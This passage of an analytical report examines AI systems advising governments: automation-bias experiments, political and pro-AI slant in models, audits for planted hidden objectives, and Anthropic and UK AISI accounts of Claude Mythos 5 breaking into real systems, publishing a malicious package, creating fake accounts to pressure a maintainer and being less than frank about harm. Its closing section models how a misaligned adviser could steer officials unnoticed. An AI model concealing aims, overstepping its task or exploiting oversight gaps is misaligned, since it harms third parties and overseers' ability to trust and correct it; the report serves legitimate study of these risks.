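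The real report contains an example of this. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, denied writing a study that the report attributed to him. He also objected to how it used research on the overprescribing of asthma drugs. Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (2025) reports that he called it "a tremendous leap of faith" to generalise to the whole country in 2025 from one Texas health programme with data from 2011 to 2015. Correcting the citation would not fix that generalisation. Deloitte's report had a similar problem with a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney. It got the title wrong, but according to the journalist's enquiry it also cited the article in support of a point about software design, when Carney was arguing against overly restrictive welfare conditions, an error that only someone who had read the article would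 notice.

A document can also mislead by omitting an option. A briefing for the invented transport ministry that wants to end cash fares on buses might correctly compare the costs of keeping cash and moving to bank cards, but never mention travel cards that passengers can buy with cash in shops. Every sentence would be true, and a minister could notice the gap only by already knowing about such cards or by asking someone who does. Long-serving officials often supply this knowledge, but by January 2026 DOT had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 attorneys.

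Definitions in a prompt can also cause errors, and these are harder to notice. Lavingia's prompt told the models to flag anything that was not "directly supporting patient care", and ProPublica showed in a separate analysis of the prompts that the tool flagged internet service. A hospital cannot function without internet service, but the label was a reasonable application of the definition, so a reviewer who checked only whether the label matched the definition would have approved it. The fault was in the word "directly", which a person chose, and outsiders could examine that choice because they had the code.

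People have always been able to slant documents in these ways, and lobbyists are paid to do it. Readers can allow for the slant in a paper they know comes from a trade association, but they can't when it comes from a model's draft that an official pasted in under the department's name.

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked it for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged without saying where it came from, and the council approved it unanimously. The public found out because Rosário revealed it afterwards. The ordinance may well have been a good one, and it seems to have had no slant worth hiding. But if it had been slanted, the councillors would have had no better chance to look for the slant, because they did not know ChatGPT had written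 the text.

Cases like his are rare in the public record partly because journalists find what they can check. A small newsroom can confirm in a week that references were invented, and the story is clear, but reporters have nothing to search for when a document omits an option. The number of citation scandals is therefore a poor guide to how often AI slants official documents, which nobody seems to have measured.

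Invented references will probably also become a less useful warning sign. Deloitte's chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old, and newer systems can look up a source before citing it. These systems could also help a sceptical official search for studies a draft left out. That would be a better check than looking up footnotes, but the official would still need to judge whether the missing studies mattered.

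## Do officials follow AI advice when it is wrong?

Professionals sometimes follow wrong AI advice, and they also reject a good deal of correct advice. In an experiment, researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. Scandals over invented references cannot show how well human review works, because nobody hears about the errors that reviewers caught.

### The school board experiments

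Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Participants saw a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95 per cent accurate.

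The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the evaluation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence. If people were prone to it, more of them should have dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm.

Participants showed no clear tendency to follow the algorithm's score more often than the consultants'. Among 605 citizens, 11.5 per cent followed the algorithm and 11.9 per cent followed the consultants. In a repeat with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When 1,345 Dutch civil servants did the same task in February 2021, they followed the algorithm less often than the consultants, at 4.8 per cent against 8.6 per cent.

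The timing probably explains much of this distrust. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to flag risky applicants. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal in their answers. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

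The researchers also tested for "selective adherence", which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the low-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. Citizens of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for a Dutch-named teacher with the same score. Most of the difference came from participants who received human advice (12.9 against 6.2 per cent). Among those advised by the algorithm, the rates were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The overall effect is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. The civil servants dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often than the Dutch-named one, perhaps because of the scandal or because they wanted to give acceptable answers.

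These experiments show more about whether the word "algorithm" adds weight to advice than about whether people catch mistakes. Nobody knew which teacher deserved to lose their job, and following a score with 95 per cent accuracy might have been sensible. A score alone is also easier to overrule than a page of reasons from a language model.

### What judges do with risk scores

Court records give some real-world support for selective adherence. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory before decisions on pretrial detention. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe research which found that judges there were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. The reform initially led to more releases, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years.

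*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk score's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, while other studies found frequent overrides. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. None of these rates measures deference very well. A judge who follows a recommendation may have been about to make the same decision anyway, and an override may be correct. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had.

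### A slanted adviser and a city budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested advice that comes with arguments. They recruited 150 US Republicans and 149 US Democrats and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They created the slant with hidden instructions, much as an operator could with a system prompt. Participants did not know that their chatbot might be biased.

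In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted a first allocation, discussed the chatbot's feedback with it in an average of five messages, and then made a final choice. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved about 8 per cent of the money from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved about the same share the other way. The changes in education spending were clearly different from those in the neutral group, but some of the smaller changes were not.

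The other task asked for opinions on obscure topics, such as a US wildlife law from 1900. The conservative chatbot reduced support for liberal-backed policies among supporters of both parties. The liberal one raised support no more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also made people more favourable. So even a chatbot that mostly declines to take sides can shift opinions.

Noticing the bias did not seem to help participants resist it. About 54 per cent of those with a biased version noticed the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. Participants who said they knew more than most about AI were swayed slightly less, but the difference was clear only among Democrats on the conservative-backed topics. These comparisons are weak because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign knowledge of AI or awareness of the bias.

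Noticing the AI's bias might not help, perhaps because the versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different subjects, such as the safety of citizens or a more equitable society. A mayor who notices a conservative slant still won't know the case for schools unless she asks for it or knew it already.

None of the allocations was factually wrong, as a false reference is, and nobody had to defend a budget to real residents. Fisher and colleagues note that earlier research on persuasion was also mixed, with autocomplete suggestions influencing people in some studies but not in others.

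### Caseworkers and physicians

Some of the best evidence on wrong chatbot answers comes from caseworkers who help low-income households apply for benefits but do not approve claims. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions each about food assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the number of wrong suggestions, from none to 21.

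Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49 per cent of the questions right. Those given the most accurate suggestions got 76 per cent, and even those given the least accurate got 57 per cent, because the questions were hard enough for a mediocre chatbot to help. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, evidently because many caseworkers gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly on their own, only about 25 would after a wrong suggestion.

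Caseworkers also ignored good suggestions. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for those working alone, but they would have scored 100 per cent by copying every answer. Nobody had told them the chatbot was always right, so some caution was reasonable. A real chatbot built for Los Angeles caseworkers answered 85 per cent of the study's questions correctly, so anyone who copied all its answers would get about one in seven wrong.

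AI advice also both helps and misleads physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then again with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. But when a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician switched to the wrong answer about 35 per cent of the time.

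Physicians kept their correct answer 92 per cent of the time when wrong advice came without a supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the time when it came with one. They were also more than twice as likely to accept correct advice when it came with a citation. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is worrying for governments because, as newer systems cite real sources more often, their remaining errors may become harder to resist.

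### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

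In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and members of the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The rates were probably higher among people who started with the right answer, because these figures include people who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

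Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent of cases). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The young members of the public did not respond clearly to either label.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' better judgement. That is possible, but participants' background in AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

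The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure may overstate their distrust of algorithms, because the number of trials suggests that it includes everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, and many of them had presumably been right already. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. According to the researchers, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

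### Does human review correct bad advice?

Governments often promise that a person will check whatever an AI system recommends. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well this prevents discrimination. They had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases.

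The Commission's own accounts of this result differ in emphasis but are compatible. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time, so 55 per cent would be only slight deference. But to be a useful check, the professionals would have had to be more sceptical of the discriminatory AI than of the fair one, and they were not. They also had biases of their own, and the fair AI reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in their decisions.

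Checking AI advice one case at a time may not reveal bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and simulated AI advice favoured some of them by race. When candidates are equally qualified, accepting the AI's choice looks harmless in each case, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. A procurement commission would have the same problem if its software slightly favoured large manufacturers whenever two bids were close.

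### Deciding before seeing the advice

An official could try to guard against bad advice by forming a view before reading it. The physicians, the cadets and the participants who played mayor all did this, and some in each group still moved towards wrong or slanted advice. The caseworkers saw each question and the chatbot's suggestion together. Their losses on easy questions look worse than the physicians', but the people, questions and advice were too different for a fair comparison. None of these experiments randomly assigned some participants to decide first and others to see the advice immediately.

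Officials who decide before reading the AI's advice may be less likely to adopt its mistakes, but also less likely to let it correct their own. If they write down their first view, colleagues can see what they changed after reading the advice. Ministers would often find it hard to form a view beforehand, because they may first meet a question in a briefing that AI helped to write.

### Workload, expertise and reasons

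Research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance. The Veterans Affairs staff who reviewed the AI's contract labels may have faced both.

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice, at least on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four studies without it used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Of the nine that found it, several paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about and had no stake in, and those that used experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker effects. The caseworkers are a partial exception, but they said that only about half of the questions reflected everyday situations in their work. Expertise may protect ministers less, because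 their decisions cover far more subjects than anyone can know well.

More accurate AI could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officials might therefore miss a rare mistake by a system that has been right for months. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for that kind of trust to develop.

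Having to answer to other people seems to help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that social accountability has reduced automation bias, which is encouraging for judges and elected officials. A form with a box for reasons may not have the same effect. If officials had to give reasons only for rejecting the AI's advice, the form might even make them defer more.

Training can also steer people towards uses where errors are easier to catch. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani laws and rulings, and training in using it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third, a control group, took the general course without JudgeGPT.

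Judges with the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those with the general course. They asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and more often asked it to improve or summarise text. In districts with a median share of such judges, courts resolved about 6.3 per cent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. This is good evidence that AI can help an overloaded court. It is weaker evidence that the judges caught the AI's mistakes, because someone who loses a case over a wrong AI answer may never find out, or may be unable to afford an appeal.

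### Would an official title make a difference?

None of these experiments compared the same AI advice with and without an official title, so the effect of formal standing on deference appears untested. The OECD has called for more research on how civil servants respond to AI, including automation bias.

Some related findings suggest that giving an AI system an official title could increase deference to it. Cadets gave more weight to advisers that had supposedly undergone extensive testing. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they expressed more trust in AI for strategic decisions when humans kept some control and international bodies provided oversight. Attitudes expressed in a survey may not predict behaviour. But officials might assume that an AI system with a cabinet seat has been tested and is supervised,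 whether or not this is true.

However, giving AI a formal role may not make officials follow its advice. Kentucky made risk scores a required part of the procedure, but the requirement's effect on releases still faded. A prominent AI minister could also make officials more suspicious of AI advice, especially after a scandal like the Dutch one.

According to OECD's *AI in Government*, the Ontario Securities Commission found that retail investors were most likely to follow financial advice from a human adviser who used AI, and had no clear preference between advice from a human alone and from AI alone. If ministers react the same way, a trusted official who presents a chatbot's analysis could be more persuasive than an AI system with a formal role.

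Researchers could test quite cheaply whether an AI's official title affects how often officials notice its mistakes. They could give two groups of officials the same flawed briefing, tell one group that it came from the cabinet's AI adviser and the other that it came from ordinary office software, and count how many in each group found the flaw.

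## Do current models give slanted or self-serving policy advice?

Fisher and colleagues deliberately slanted the chatbots that changed how people playing mayors set their budgets. A government that buys an ordinary model might get a slant that nobody planned. The advice might favour one side of politics, or AI systems and the companies that make them. More seriously, the model might have an aim its users do not know about.

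Researchers have repeatedly found political slant in models, though the results depend heavily on what they ask. Models also overrate AI in at least some kinds of estimate. Researchers have deliberately built models with hidden aims and found those aims hard to detect, but no public evidence shows that any government's AI adviser has one.

### Political slant

Most chatbots lean left on political questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100, the most conservative, to +100, the most liberal. Seven models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Elon Musk's Grok, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero could be chance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models, when asked, describe their default position as centrist, but their answers to individual propositions place them on the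 libertarian left.

Such tests mostly concern general principles, but governments need advice on particular measures. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) examined both in Switzerland. It compared 66 models' answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire with 75 policy questions, with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left and steadily less with members further to the right. But on actual Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two centrist parties.

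Two of the models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Consistently opposing change is also a slant, and a minister would struggle to spot it in a single briefing because caution usually sounds reasonable.

A model's answer can depend as much on the language of the question as on its content. Barmettler found that GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across languages 98 per cent of the time, but a Mistral model only 50 per cent. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and varied the prompts. The models nearly always took a side, but their stance stayed the same in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language had the largest effect. An Albanian ministry therefore can't assume that a model tested in English will give the same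 advice in Albanian.

*Left Leaning Models* (2025) found that models tend to weigh economic outcomes, such as growth and equality, as people on the left would. It had models judge five economic policies, including fiscal stimulus and trade liberalisation, while varying the predicted effects on growth, inequality, debt and other outcomes. The results were similar across models. This lean is not necessarily a mistake, because how much growth a country should give up for more equality is a question of values.

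Research can show that an answer about economic cause and effect is wrong. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models whether particular causes raised or lowered particular outcomes, in cases where empirical research had established the answer. Seventeen models were more accurate when the correct answer was the one supporters of government intervention would expect than when it was the one supporters of free markets would. Their wrong answers also leaned towards the pro-intervention answer, and giving them an example first did not remove the skew. For example, such a model would be more likely to answer wrongly if research had found that a subsidy destroyed jobs than if it had found that the subsidy created them.

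This is probably the most important result for governments, because a minister can allow for an adviser's known values more easily than for facts that are wrong in a predictable direction. Still, slant may not be the biggest problem with advice on legislation. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the bills' official explanations and concluded that invented content was a greater risk than a stable ideological lean, and that the problem depended partly on how well the training data covered the subject. Ordinary errors may therefore be a greater risk than slant for smaller countries, if training data covers them less well.

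### Foreign policy and simulated crises

In foreign policy, a model's bias can be towards the use of force rather than a political party. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI developed the benchmark together. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions.

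In one scenario, a country rejects an old border treaty because the disputed area contains valuable resources, and the model must advise it either to accept the treaty or to send in troops. When such questions offered only two options, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used only scenarios that all five countries shared, so a British minister and a Russian minister could describe the same dispute and receive different advice.

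The options offered also affected the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was doing nothing, but it usually recommended a threat when that was an option. An official who asks a model to choose between two options may get a more extreme recommendation than one who lists three.

Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between models only on escalation. They had no correct answers to compare the models' advice with, since experts disagree about when a country should use force. They also tested the models only in English. All seven models are now old, so the study shows that popular models have given different countries different advice, but not that today's models still do.

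*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in games that lasted many turns. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

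At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. But all-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against those models. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But a ministry that had tested the model only in slow-moving crises would have formed the wrong impression of it.

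Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules of the game probably explain part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded would usually lose ground. Some of the instructions also encouraged boldness. They described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk, and in some games they told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever side they played. This is good reason to think the models really differ, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would be under other rules.

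Simulated crises are useful for comparisons because researchers can change either the model or the situation while holding the other fixed. They cannot show how often an adviser to a real government would recommend force. Payne's models acted as leaders, whereas a real adviser would answer questions from ministers who also hear from diplomats and generals, and would not earn points for taking territory. No humans played the game, so its results don't show whether people would have been more careful. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario, but those models were even older.

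### Preference for AI

Governments increasingly ask AI systems about AI, so a preference for AI would be more awkward in these advisers than a political slant, which has nothing to do with their being machines. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus tested 11 models for this preference, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

The researchers first asked the models 100 questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. None of the questions mentioned AI, yet it appeared in 75 per cent of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place. This may have been sensible advice, since nobody knows how often AI should appear on such a list. The questions also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options at the moment, which makes models more likely to recommend AI.

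The other tests had correct answers. The models estimated the salaries of 2,004 jobs listed in US government records, half of them AI jobs and half similar jobs outside AI. They overestimated the AI salaries by 11 per cent on average and the others by 3.5 per cent. When the researchers gave a job an AI title and left every other detail the same, the estimate rose by about 10 per cent, though the AI jobs actually paid only 2.7 per cent more than the similar jobs. The models also estimated how many degrees and other qualifications American programmes awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28 per cent more than those for similar programmes in other areas of computing, so a general bias towards technology does not fully explain the difference. All 11 models erred in the same direction in both tests.

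The models had no access to search, and the researchers switched off or minimised their step-by-step reasoning where they could. An adviser with search could look up a salary instead of guessing it, but policy advice often depends on figures that nobody can look up, such as how much work a new system would save.

Models also seem to prefer text that other models wrote. Trabelsi and colleagues cite this finding from *AI–AI bias*, a 2025 paper by Laurito and colleagues, and note similar results for models that rank documents. If an AI system evaluates bids, as Albania plans, a company that drafts its bid with AI could score higher than an equally good company that does not, and the losing company would probably never know why. Other work suggests that the preference has limits, as Bo and colleagues reported in 2026 that models' biases toward algorithms or human experts were inconsistent.

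None of this research tests whether models favour their own makers. A model could overrate AI in general without preferring Google's products to OpenAI's. Researchers could test for such favouritism by asking models from several companies to compare the same products. The results would matter to a government that uses a model to choose its next AI supplier.

### A ministry considers automation

Suppose a ministry receives 200,000 applications a year for disabled parking permits. Staff process each one at a cost of €12, or €2.4 million a year, and applicants wait six weeks. A supplier offers an AI system that would complete the simple applications and pass the rest to staff, at the same €12 each. The system would cost €1.2 million a year, so the ministry would save money only if the system completed more than half of the applications.

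In fact, it would complete 45 per cent, and the ministry would spend €2.52 million, a little more than before. The officials don't know this, so they ask a language model for an estimate. If the model overestimates the share by 28 per cent, the size of the gap for degree programmes, its estimate will be about 58 per cent, and the ministry will expect to save around €190,000 a year. Nobody has measured how far models overrate AI on questions like this, but any overestimate of more than about 11 per cent would make the loss look like a saving.

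The preference could also affect the advice before anyone calculates a cost. If officials ask for the best ways to shorten the wait, the model may rank AI first and leave out simplifying the form or making permits last longer. Testing the system on 1,000 old applications would reveal the wrong percentage but not the missing options.

A model could make both mistakes without any aim of its own. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models may have learned their optimism from enthusiastic writing about AI in their training data. They also point to system prompts that tell a model it is an AI assistant, and to human raters who prefer ambitious answers. Their experiments do not show which of these possible causes matters most.

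### Finding a hidden aim

Researchers can detect a general bias by collecting enough answers, but this may not reveal an aim that a model conceals. In a 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic's Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately created a model with a concealed aim.

Developers often train a chatbot using a second program, called a reward model, which scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents that described flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others described only in the documents. Its aim was to do whatever a reward model would score highly, even if this did not help the user, and further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

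Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Most governments that rent a model from a supplier have the same limited access as the fourth team.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. Some of these behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, would matter a great deal in a model advising a cabinet. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. It had ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be correct, but it succeeded in only 35.5 per cent of runs when all it could do was chat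 with the model.

The agent succeeded in 58 per cent of runs with the best additional tool. This tool had the model continue raw text instead of replying as a chatbot, which can bring out information that its chat replies leave out. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped in some cases but were less effective overall. Unlike the agent, the three successful teams in the earlier experiment had the advantage of being able to search the training data.

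Detection also depended on the kind of behaviour. The agent easily detected flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation. A geopolitical loyalty may show up only when someone asks about the relevant country, so an AI cabinet adviser could answer thousands of questions about schools and pensions without revealing it.

These experiments show that a language model can have a hidden aim and that chatting with it is a poor way to detect one. They don't show that ordinary training produces such aims, because the researchers planted them in every case. A stronger investigator might also detect more of them. Another weakness of tests before an appointment is that the model may suspect it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that such awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos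 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models.

### Recklessness in cybersecurity tests

The clearest evidence of misaligned behaviour that nobody implanted comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target and retrieve secret data. They also had a message saying they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

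In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that these systems were part of a simulation.

The model had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised it as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in ways that let it carry on with the task, and that it was reckless about possible harm. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

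Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what had happened in any of the four incidents, and no sign that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. But Mythos 5 was not entirely frank. When investigators paused the record of the incident and asked about possible harm, the model acknowledged some in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note.

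Deception did play a part in a separate incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the same model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

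The institute's researchers then recreated the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in cases where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

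Hacking exercises are very different from policy advice. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack, and its released models have safeguards that were switched off in these tests. But explaining away inconvenient evidence could also be harmful in a ministry. A model told to find €50 million in savings might treat reports of hardship as exaggerated because accepting them would mean missing the target. No study has shown a model doing this in policy advice, but it seems a more natural extension of the incidents than a secret plan.

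### From present models to later ones

No current model is known to have used policy advice to pursue an aim of its own. A later model could do so only if its training produced an aim that stayed the same across many separate conversations, and if the model promoted that aim through its advice without officials noticing.

The second condition looks fairly easy to meet. An investigator looking for hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models often missed them, and most ministers are not looking for any. The first condition is much less certain. Political slant shows that training can produce a lasting tendency by accident, but a model that leans left on a questionnaire and towards the centre in a referendum does not seem to be pursuing a goal. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were too persistent in pursuing the task people had given them, which is almost the opposite of pursuing a private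 goal.

More capable models may not behave worse. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better in a real system, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

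## How could formal standing help a misaligned adviser shape decisions?

Suppose a later model had a lasting aim of its own and a government made it an adviser. In nearly all the roles that governments have given AI so far, people still have the right to decide, so the model could promote its aim only by getting officials to accept its recommendations. Whether they accept a bad one depends a good deal on what they know from other sources. Giving the model an official seat can change what they learn from those sources, even if the software stays the same.

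### Formal and real authority

The basic problem predates AI advisers. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied bosses and human subordinates who want somewhat different things. A boss has formal authority, so she can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows little about the options and some of them would be disastrous, she does better to approve his proposal than to choose one herself, as long as his aims are not too different from hers. He then has real authority, or effective control over the decision, without the right to make it.

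A simplified version of their model needs three numbers:

- *E* is the chance that the official is independently informed.
- *e* is the chance that the adviser has a usable recommendation.
- *a* is the chance that the recommendation is also what the official would want if informed.

An official makes her own choice if she is informed and otherwise approves whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and an unwanted choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*(1 − *a*).

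If *e* = 0.9, *a* = 0.95 and *E* = 0.7, the adviser's choice prevails in 270 of 1,000 decisions, of which 13.5 are unwanted. If *E* is instead 0.3, it prevails in 630, of which 31.5 are unwanted. The adviser is equally good in both cases, but officials who know less let through more than twice as many unwanted recommendations. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real cabinet.

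In the full model, *E* depends on how hard the boss tries to inform herself. Her incentive to do so is proportional to (1 − *ae*) times what she has at stake. For the adviser above, 1 − *ae* is 0.145. If only half of its recommendations were wanted, the figure would be 0.55, so officials have about a quarter as much reason to check the better adviser as the worse one. That is sensible if the adviser deserves the trust, but officials have to estimate *a* from the advice they have seen, and a misaligned adviser could earn a high estimate by doing excellent work for a year on matters irrelevant to its aim.

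Aghion and Tirole also expect bosses to check less when they have too many subjects to oversee or must decide quickly. If several bosses share the benefits of a good decision, as members of a cabinet seem to, each may leave the checking to the others.

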